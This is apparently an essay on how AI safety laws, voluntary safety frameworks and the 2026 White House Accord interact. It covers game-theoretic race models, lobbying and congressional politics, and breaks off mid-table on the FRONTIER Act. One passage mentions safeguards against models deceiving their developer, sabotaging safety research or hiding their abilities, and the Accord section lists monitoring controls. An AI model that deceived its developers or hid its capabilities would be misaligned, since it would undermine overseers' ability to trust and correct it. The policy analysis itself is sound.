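Each developer earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, but if both are careless they get 0.6 instead of the 1 they would get if both were careful. This conflict exists only at intermediate risk. If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones. If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, disasters are so likely that careful behavior prevails without intervention.

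Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be careful before the race starts. A pledge takes effect only if both make it. Anyone who pledges and is then careless can suffer a penalty that reduces its speed, while a developer that refuses to pledge can't. This produces five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge-keeper | Yes | Careful if the other also pledges, otherwise careless |
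| Enforcer | Yes | The same, and punishes a partner that breaks its pledge |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always careless |
| Independent | No | Always careful |

The researchers simulate a population of 100 whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well and occasionally try something new, rather than assuming that developers calculate the best strategy. They then work out how much time the population spends on each strategy.

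Open risk-takers dominate at low risk, enforcers in the lower part of the intermediate range, and independents at higher risk. Each outcome is roughly the best one for the developers as a group. A penalty on all careless conduct does worse. If it is effective and easy to impose, it suppresses risk-taking even where both developers would gain from it, and if it is hard to impose, too much carelessness remains at intermediate risk.

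Enforcers do better than open risk-takers largely because they are careful only when the other developer has pledged. At *p* = 60%, an open risk-taker gets 0.6 against an enforcer, compared with 1.2 against a developer that is always careful, while two enforcers get 1 each. The clauses that tie some developers' safeguards to their rivals' conduct are a milder version of this threat. OpenAI's clause permits far less than full carelessness, so it gives rivals a much weaker reason to make their own pledges.

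The penalty serves mainly to deter cheats, and it has to be strong. In one version of the model, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer finishes first. In another, the enforcer's speed falls to zero, the cheat still wins, and some cheats survive in the population. The results are similar when an outside institution, such as the EU, imposes the penalty instead of the developers, but a weaker institutional penalty makes pledges less effective at intermediate risk.

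This supports laws that enforce private promises, but the existing laws differ from the model in important ways. Their fines don't slow a developer down. A large developer in California can't stay out because it must publish a framework, but it can publish one that promises very little, which would make it close to an open risk-taker. Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code also differs from staying out in the model, since Meta must still satisfy the AI Act.

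Disasters in the model also hurt only the careless developer. When Han and colleagues call risk-taking "beneficial" at low risk, they count the developers' gains and ignore bystanders. If a disaster could kill people who had no part in the race, society would want developers to take care at risks well below 33%. Letting developers decide means a regulator doesn't need to know the risk in advance, which is useful with a new technology, but this advantage depends on developers bearing most of the harm.

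Han and colleagues also note that a vaccine maker needs approval, based on evidence of safety, before it can collect its prize, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system and collect straight away. Any penalty in an AI race therefore has to come from somewhere else.

### Why developers may promise less

Enforcement can also make developers more reluctant to promise anything. Suppose the developer with the six-week test will cut it short in one release out of ten whatever the law does, because an early release is worth so much. The promise costs it an average of $0.5 million per release without the law (a tenth of $5 million) and $1.05 million with it. If customers' trust in the promise is worth $0.8 million per release, the developer makes the promise without the law and withdraws it under the law. Without a promise to break, it loses nothing by cutting the test short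 for small gains as well, so safety falls.

The result changes if enforcement makes customers trust the promise more. If that trust raises the promise's value from $0.8 million to $1.2 million, the developer leaves it in the policy. The law therefore encourages promises when it raises their value to customers by more than it raises the expected cost of breaking them. Developers are most likely to drop promises about catastrophic risk, because customers have little reason to pay for them.

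A developer's lawyers will rarely need to delete a promise, because they can weaken it by changing "six weeks" to "an appropriate period" and "will" to "may". Vaguer wording gives the attorney general less to enforce and employees a weaker argument when a manager wants to release early. It doesn't prove that the developer has become less careful, since it may run exactly the same tests as before.

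The EU Code is less exposed to this problem because signatories don't write all their own promises. A developer that wants a vaguer framework still has to meet the ten commitments or prove its compliance with the AI Act another way. The drawback is that officials and experts have to know which commitments are worth having.

### The ratchet effect

Frontier developers may also hide good practice if a regulator is likely to turn the best practice it can see into a duty. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the Soviet Union, a factory manager who beat one year's production target could expect a higher one the next year, so managers had reason to hold back.

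Suppose a developer invents a test that costs $4 million a year and has an even chance of proving useless. If the developer keeps the test private, it can drop it. If it publishes the test and there is a 30% chance that regulators then require it, the developer faces an expected cost of $0.6 million a year from having to run a useless test. The small gain in reputation from publishing might not be worth that.

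One developer's practice could become a duty for all developers in several ways. All three states require a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Developers don't have to adopt these practices, but one that ignored a practice all its rivals had published would face questions about why. New York's office can add disclosure rules and must recommend any changes to the act in its annual report. The EU Code's safety chapter describes state-of-the-art practices, and the state of the art advances when developers publish better ones.

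A developer's own framework also has a ratchet effect, though a smaller one. Adding a safeguard to the framework is easy, but removing it requires a public justification, so a cautious manager may try a new safeguard for a year before writing it down. That could be good management, but if the safeguard never appears in the framework, rivals can't learn about it and copy it. The ratchet effect would then weaken the race to the top even if no developer did less safety work.

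Some features of the laws reduce the risk of a ratchet effect, in which developers keep safety practices unpublished because the law might make them mandatory. California and Illinois encourage developers to publish more than the law requires and let them redact trade secrets. The states also don't set technical standards themselves, so one developer's new test would take a long time to become a general duty. And a developer that will keep running its test anyway may want the law to require it, because its rivals would then have to pay for it too. The ratchet effect will be hard to detect even if it is common, since a researcher would have to count practices that developers chose not to publish.

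### Frameworks before and after January 2026

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how a developer can keep its legal duties separate from its voluntary commitments. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause training if safeguards were inadequate.

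This arrangement could help safety. Anthropic can put experimental or ambitious promises in the voluntary policy without asking its lawyers whether it can keep every one, which weakens both the incentive to promise less and the ratchet. But the state may be unable to enforce the most demanding promises. The separation may also be incomplete. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so an attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is one too. Even if it isn't, the ban on false statements covers any claim a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

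The end of Anthropic's pause promise is weak evidence that regulation crowds out voluntary commitments. The timing fits, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. If fear of enforcement had been the reason, Anthropic would more likely have weakened its compliance document than a policy it regarded as voluntary.

xAI's framework may be an example of law having the opposite effect. The company replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, the month in which the EU's duties took effect and just after it announced that it would sign the Code's safety chapter. It was also overdue on its Seoul promise, so the law wasn't the only pressure.

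The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, 2026, is the clearest example of a promise in a company's safety framework becoming a legal question. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, but wrote that it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level. Fortune (2026) reported that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company won't release a model rated high-risk until it has put safeguards in place.

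Five days later, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. According to the group, OpenAI's framework required that a model rated high for cybersecurity risk also have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks.

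The ambiguity probably wasn't a response to SB 53, because OpenAI had last made a major revision to the framework in April 2025, five months before the governor signed the law. But it shows why a developer might prefer ambiguous wording in future. OpenAI could argue that it had complied with the reading it intended, whereas it would have had little defence against a claim of non-compliance if the framework had clearly required the safeguards.

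The case also shows how enforcement could discourage caution. OpenAI exposed itself to the allegation by giving the model a high rating without definitive evidence. A developer that expects legal trouble from a cautious rating may wait for proof next time, leaving the public without the safeguards that an early rating triggers. A regulator could reduce this risk by counting a precautionary rating in the developer's favour when judging a disputed promise.

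Experts questioned the same safeguards again in July 2026, telling Fortune that OpenAI might not have properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute because the risk summaries that developers send to California about internal use are confidential, but the attorney general could investigate and sue.

A watchdog's allegation or a critical news story is not enforcement. New York and Illinois can't have enforced their framework duties yet, because those duties haven't taken effect. Until a court decides how closely a developer must follow its own written commitments, developers have to guess how much liability a commitment could create.

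Comparing developers' frameworks from before and after January 2026 cannot separate the effect of the law from that of competition. Models were becoming more dangerous and rivalry was intensifying in the same months, and SB 53 began to bind all the largest developers on the same day, which left no similar group for comparison. A developer could have weakened a promise out of legal caution or out of worry about a rival.

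Researchers could compare promises within each company to help tell whether fear of enforcement or competition is making them vaguer. SB 53 makes promises about catastrophic risk enforceable, but not, for example, promises to protect teenagers who talk to chatbots. If only the promises about catastrophic risk became vaguer after January 2026, fear of enforcement would be the more likely cause, because competition would probably weaken both kinds. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, although so few companies train frontier models that one unusual company could determine the result.

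## Whether voluntary safety measures delay or weaken law

Developers' promises can also affect which laws pass. A company that dislikes a proposed law can lobby against it, or it can voluntarily do part of what the law would require, which leaves its critics with less to campaign for. If this delays, weakens or prevents the law, the company has forestalled it. This can happen without the company intending it, because a legislator who opposes regulation can cite a safety promise regardless of why the company made it.

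### How voluntary effort can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a well-known economic model of forestalling, with pollution as their example. The moves come in this order:

1. Firms decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily.
2. People who want less pollution see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning costs them time and money.
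3. If they campaign, they and the firms compete for influence over the law. If they don't, the voluntary cuts are all they get.

Because firms move first, they can adopt just enough voluntary safety measures to make a campaign for regulation not worth its cost. This is similar to how an established firm might keep out a newcomer by making entry unprofitable, except that here the firms keep their opponents out of politics by making them better off.

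Here is how this could work for an AI developer, using invented numbers. Suppose campaigners value each unit of safety work at $10 million. A campaign costs them $30 million and has a 50% chance of producing a law that requires 10 units. If the developer does nothing, the campaign has an expected benefit of $50 million, so it goes ahead. If the developer already does 4 units, a law would add only 6. The expected benefit is then $30 million, which is no more than the cost, so the campaign doesn't go ahead.

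| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary units needed to prevent it | Expected units if the developer did nothing voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 75% | 6 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 7 | 10 |

At 25%, a campaign would cost more than its expected benefit even against a developer that did nothing, so the developer has no political reason to act. As the threat of law grows, the developer has to do more to deter one. Voluntary effort under a serious threat is therefore partly a response to that threat, and a government that ruled out legislation could expect less voluntary effort.

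Preventing a campaign isn't always worthwhile for the developer. If a campaign cost only $20 million and had an even chance of success, the developer would have to do 6 units to prevent it. It would do better to let the campaign go ahead, because it would then expect to do only 5 units.

In the 50% case with the $30 million campaign, forestalling the campaign makes both sides better off. The campaigners get 4 units worth $40 million, instead of an expected $20 million after paying for the campaign. The developer does 4 units instead of an expected 5. Maxwell and colleagues likewise find that self-regulation can benefit everyone in their model once the costs of influencing policy are included.

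But expected safety has fallen by one unit, which people outside the campaign may have needed. If each unit costs the developer $4 million, forestalling leaves the developer and the campaigners $24 million better off between them. Society as a whole still loses if the missing unit was worth more than $24 million to everyone else. With catastrophic risk, everyone else includes people in other countries and future generations, so it is easy to imagine the unit being worth more than that.

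The campaigners can also lose if they misjudge the voluntary work. Suppose they believe the developer does 4 units when it really does 1. They don't campaign and get $10 million worth of safety, when a campaign would have given them an expected $25 million after its cost. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of how company practices affect support for law, reviews earlier research and similarly notes that replacing law with self-regulation can save costs, but that the benefit depends on genuine effort and may be smaller than that of government regulation.

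Even genuine self-regulation can be slow to arrive. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how activists, firms and a regulator respond to each other over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A two-year delay might do more harm in frontier AI than in an industry whose products change slowly, because developers can release several generations of models in that time.

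Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of their theory against American data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases more when the threat increased. The measure is imperfect, because places with many conservationists probably also have many customers and employees who dislike pollution. The data are stronger evidence for the link between threat and voluntary effort than for the theory's next step, that this effort prevents a law.

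### Experiments on people who want regulation

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested that next step in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that can demand environmental rules, to see how each reacted to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies restrain their own conduct without being legally required to. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists.

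Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. This is perhaps unsurprising for voters, who may know little about an issue and be glad to hear that somebody is dealing with it. The effect on activists and officials is more worrying for supporters of regulation, because activists organise the campaigns and officials help to make the rules.

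The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A law can bind companies that would never volunteer, but this is less of a reason to pass one if they have all joined already. Developers that want to avoid legislation therefore have a reason to recruit their least willing rivals, even into a weak agreement. A demanding agreement that one large developer refuses to join may improve safety more than a weak one that everyone joins, but be less likely to prevent a law.

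These experiments measured attitudes. In a real campaign, people would also hear activists and journalists dispute the companies' claims. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that private regulation gives corporations power but has limits as a political strategy. Their participants were also judging environmental rules. Voters may find promises about AI harder to judge, which could make them more trusting or more suspicious.

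The two experiments in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* provide some evidence to the contrary. Public support for a law could rise when companies announced that they were adopting the practices it would require, though the effect depended on people's politics. Such a change may draw attention to a problem and show that the remedy is practical.

The two sets of results can both be right because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about regulation much stricter than companies' existing practice, while the other study covered laws that would make that practice compulsory. Voluntary action may therefore help a law that requires the same practice but hurt a stricter one. For AI, that would mean more legislation than a simple theory of forestalling predicts, but the laws would be close to what developers had already accepted.

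### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

Soon after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, AI researchers argued about whether such policies would delay or weaken regulation. A month later, Paul Christiano, who ran a nonprofit that had helped develop the idea, the Alignment Research Center, defended the policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought their adoption by developers would make effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had expected the opposite.

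In his view, a published policy gives outsiders something definite to criticise and a basis for pressing a developer to improve. It also creates urgency inside the company, which has said in advance what protections it needs before continuing. He thought that even very good policies would leave considerable risk, and that a well-enforced global pause would reduce it further. But a pause would be costly and politically difficult, so he didn't want it to be the only option.

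Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, replied almost immediately in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that the policies lacked basic parts of risk management, understated the danger, and let companies claim more than they delivered. He expected the approach to do harm by default and wanted governments to build on established risk-management methods.

Aviation regulators decide how rare a catastrophic failure must be, and the manufacturer then has to show that its design meets that standard. A responsible scaling policy typically doesn't state how likely a disaster would still be with the developer's safeguards in place, so a legislator could read the whole policy and not know whether the remaining risk was one in a hundred or one in a million.

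Christiano was right that voluntary policies wouldn't prevent regulation altogether. California, New York and Illinois built their laws around developers' own frameworks, and a developer that breaks a commitment in its framework can now face a penalty.

The legislatures let developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, copying the gap that Campos had complained about, which supports his position. SaferAI's low scores for developers' frameworks also support it, although SaferAI's choice of criteria may have favoured his side.

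His claim that the policies displaced something better is harder to establish because it depends on what legislators would otherwise have done. California had tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill also relied on safety protocols written by developers, but it required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down. The legislature passed it after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks, so the frameworks hadn't satisfied most of California's legislators.

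Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them. He didn't argue that developers were already regulating themselves. A year later, he signed SB 53, which required less. This fits the pattern suggested by the two sets of experiments, that a law close to existing practice passes more easily than one that goes further. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies fought harder against the bill that would have cost them more.

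The EU's Code of Practice suggests that a government can start from companies' voluntary frameworks without copying all their gaps. The officials and experts who drafted it kept the companies' format but added risks that every signatory must assess.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order suggesting that AI companies give the government their latest models for a 30-day review before release. According to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, the companies hoped the order would strengthen their case for a federal law. The next day, Sam Altman promoted OpenAI's proposals on Capitol Hill, which included a mandatory review of models.

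Christiano's argument, applied to testing, implies that a voluntary review could make a mandatory one easier to introduce. Officials would learn how long the tests take and which kinds of access they require, and companies that had been through several reviews would find it harder to call them impossible.

The order may also have made a deal harder to reach. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Semafor that before Trump signed it "we were willing to talk". Her remark is the closest thing to direct evidence that the voluntary review hindered legislation, but she didn't explain it, and Congress had other reasons to wait. It had only a few weeks left to legislate before the midterm campaign, and many Democrats wanted to negotiate after an election they expected to win.

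By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were publicly asking for more government oversight. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the president as the leading opponent of their request. He called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely deferred to him. The companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence two weeks later, so the Accord can't have caused that opposition.

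### What the Accord requires

The Accord is a one-page document that Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026. Each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
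2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Two companies could therefore both claim to have kept their word, even if one hired a demanding evaluator and gave it wide access while the other hired a friendly one and showed it very little.

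As written, the Accord goes further than the California and New York laws because it calls for an outside audit. Its layers on internal checks and board oversight address governance, a weak point of developers' frameworks. If all six companies carried out these promises well, safety could improve noticeably without any new law.

Nobody can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The six who signed were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the meeting but didn't sign. The Accord therefore leaves out two companies that have published safety frameworks of their own. If the experiments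 on voluntary programmes apply here, this incomplete coverage of the industry should make the Accord somewhat less effective at reducing demand for a law.

The Accord leaves open the possibility of legislation, stating that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signers also committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology.

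Others saw the Accord mainly as a decision not to regulate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them as a strength. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the Accord with the president's June order, which set up a way for the government to examine models before release. In September he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing".

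### Whether anyone used the Accord against a law

On the day of the signing, Congress had a bill before it that would have created an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, which would have turned the voluntary 30-day review into a longer, compulsory one. They would also have had to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

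Johnson came closest to using the Accord as an argument against legislation. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he resisted calls for regulation after the White House meeting and didn't commit to writing any bill. He instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, and promised that Congress would keep deliberating. When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

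Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, gave other reasons for blocking Warner's bill. He said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, wanted a role for independent judges, and insisted that a federal standard deal with the growing number of state laws. He also said he was working with senators from both parties on his own bill on catastrophic AI risk. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, so the episode doesn't show how the Senate would have voted.

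The Accord didn't satisfy the bill's supporters. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when it could lower the value of their shares. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing in a newspaper article published the same day. Thom Tillis, another Republican, was more hopeful about voluntary rules. He suggested finding out which rules the industry could operate under and perhaps building a certification scheme from them. The state laws came about in a similar way.

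One powerful legislator offered the Accord in place of a legislative plan, while the senator who blocked the bill relied on different arguments. This is some evidence that the Accord forestalled legislation, but Congress might not have acted without it either. Congress has often failed to regulate technology when companies offered nothing comparable. AP notes that Congress wrote no AI rules after the Biden administration asked for them in 2023, and that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled.

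Lyon's explanation in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) fits this history better. He studies agreements in which governments give companies favourable publicity and modest technical help in return for meeting environmental goals. Earlier research treated these agreements as a cheaper alternative to a law that the government could otherwise pass. In Lyon's model, they can also be weak tools that a government uses because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. On this view, the Accord would be a result of the deadlock over federal law, and removing it would reduce companies' commitments without producing a statute.

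The Accord's modest terms fit that explanation, because companies facing little prospect of a federal law don't need to offer much to avoid one. But more than two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed outside evaluators, in more detail than the Accord requires, so the threat of a federal law can't be their only reason. State laws, customers, staff and the companies' own fears about the technology may all have mattered.

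An arrangement that results from deadlock can also prolong it. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. The report is therefore due in early February 2027, a month after the new Congress meets. Members who would rather not vote on a bill can ask to wait for the report, and then for more time to see whether the companies keep their promises under the Accord.

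### What the public wants

Americans still appear to want AI rules despite developers' voluntary promises. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

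Wiblin doesn't name the pollsters, but his first figure matches a spring 2025 Gallup survey. Gallup asked people to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

That question shows whether people favor safety rules or speed when they have to choose. It didn't cover whether the rules should be binding, or whether an industry agreement with outside auditors would be enough. Someone could want safety rules, hear about the Accord and decide that the problem was being dealt with. If Gallup's survey is Wiblin's source, people answered it more than a year before the Accord existed. Researchers could test this better by describing the Accord to half of a random sample and then asking everyone about a specific bill, such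 as Warner's.

The November midterm elections gave a rougher indication. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. The Accord had not removed the subject from politics. But the poll combined two issues, and someone worried about a data centre raising local electricity prices may have no opinion about testing frontier models. Wiblin himself ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing against the president's party.

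More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

A presidential veto is a much larger obstacle. Overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes, so even united Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The Accord could therefore delay a federal law without changing public opinion, just by giving the president and 34 senators a reason to wait.

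## Which rules developers ask for, and why

Some developers that signed the Accord have also asked for a law that would bind them. Their leaders may believe the technology is dangerous. But a company that cared only about profit could also want regulation, and might ask for rules that do little for safety.

### Three business reasons to want a rule

A company may want a law that makes its rivals pay costs it already pays. Suppose a careful developer spends $50 million a year on safety tests that its rival skips. A law requiring the tests would cost the careful developer nothing extra and remove the rival's advantage. Similarly, in the race models, a developer can gain from a limit on everyone that it wouldn't accept alone.

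A developer may also want a rule that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the developer. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own average cost, as long as the measure lets it raise its price by more. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

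Suppose a compulsory audit costs every developer $20 million a year. A startup that makes a profit of $15 million on $100 million of sales would now lose $5 million a year, so it closes. If a large developer picks up half of those sales and keeps half of that revenue as profit, it gains $25 million. After paying for its own audit, it is $5 million better off, even if the audits make nobody safer. If the law exempted the startup, the large developer would be $20 million worse off.

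A company may also want one mild rule in place of many strict ones. A developer that expects several states to pass demanding laws could reduce its own obligations by campaigning for a weaker federal law that displaces them all.

These reasons predict different behaviour:

| Reason | The rule compared with the company's own practice | Small firms | Where the company spends money |
|---|---|---|---|
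| Bind rivals to costs it already bears | Close to what it already does | Can be exempt, unless they are serious rivals | Passing the rule |
| Raise rivals' costs | Can go further, if rivals would find it harder to comply | Covered | Passing the rule, fighting exemptions |
| Replace strict rules with a mild one | Weaker than the rules it would displace | Covered or exempt | Passing the federal rule, fighting state ones |

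A company that sincerely wants safer AI will often fit the first row, because it will have adopted the measures before asking for a law. Spending money to support a rule that forces the company to do more than it does now and gives it no advantage over anyone would be stronger evidence of sincerity. The motive also matters less than what the rule does, because a developer that wants to burden a careless rival may still help pass a law that prevents an accident.

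### The fight over SB 1047

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly all startups, so the fight doesn't look like an attempt by large developers to shut out small ones. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, when Congress was not close to passing any. Its argument is consistent with wanting one mild rule or none.

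Anthropic asked for amendments that would weaken the state's power to act before a disaster. After legislators made some of them, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though xAI hadn't yet published a safety framework, so he wasn't asking for a rule that his company already met.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI startups, also fought the bill. Opponents argued that it would lead large developers to stop releasing models that startups could download and adapt. If they were right, exempting startups from the duties wouldn't have fully protected them.

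### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for much more than the state laws require. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The legislative proposal that Anthropic released with his essay has four main parts:

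1. A qualified third party tests every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
2. The government can block or deter the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.
3. Developers protect their model weights to a strong security standard and regularly test their defences.
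4. Developers promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Anthropic already did much of the testing and security work in the proposal, so those requirements would mainly bind its rivals. A legal power to block its releases would go well beyond its existing practice. The proposal would also have required a third-party test of Mythos 5.1, though not necessarily by Britain's institute.

Developers who accept the blocking power give up less than it first appears, because the US government was already intervening without a statute designed for the purpose. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, cyber fears led officials to improvise restrictions twice in the summer of 2026, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Amodei wants the power limited to the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a developer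 might prefer a power with known limits to improvised restrictions.

A computing threshold would exempt most startups but cover a newcomer with enough money to train a frontier model. The proposal therefore can't do much to exclude companies that build on other developers' models, though it could slow down a new competitor at the frontier. Anthropic also backed the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to escape state rules. Those laws required fairly little new work from Anthropic, however, because it already published much of what they require.

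By July, Altman and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had published proposals of their own. Axios reports that all three men want outsiders to test frontier models before the public gets them. They also want a body that can set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems. And all three want the United States to set the terms, instead of a patchwork of states or rival national regimes. They disagree about who should have the final say:

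| Proposal | Modelled on | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The FAA | A federal agency could block a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers | The industry would fund a standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum would certify companies and countries, using access to models and markets as leverage |

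Hassabis's plan would require the least of Google at the start, because Google can already choose to have its models reviewed. It would go beyond current practice only if the reviews became compulsory. Altman's plan is the most ambitious, but many governments would have to agree to it, and a developer takes little risk by supporting a demanding rule that is unlikely to take effect soon.

### Where the money went

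Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's testing proposal and a companion policy on job losses. By then, AI companies and their investors had already put large sums into the 2026 elections:

| Recipient or organiser | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national framework instead of separate state rules |
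| Meta's own political committees | $65 million planned for state elections | Candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

These are early figures, so the totals by election day were probably higher. Anthropic's donation is evidence that it is sincere, because it paid to support regulation that would apply to itself. But it may also have had a business motive, since a company that wanted to bind less careful rivals would pay for the same thing.

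The spending of Leading the Future, a political committee, is consistent with its donors wanting a single, mild national rule. Its first public target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, even though the act's main duties apply only to large developers. But a committee can call for a national framework without supporting any particular bill, and its donors might be just as happy if Congress passed nothing.

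OpenAI's position is harder to infer. Its president, Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million of their own money in 2025. OpenAI has supported some state AI laws, while Brockman has helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who wrote one. A lawmaker trying to judge what OpenAI would accept could reasonably give weight to both the company's support and Brockman's spending.

### The FRONTIER Act

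Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. Its duties increase with a developer's size, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists them:

| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
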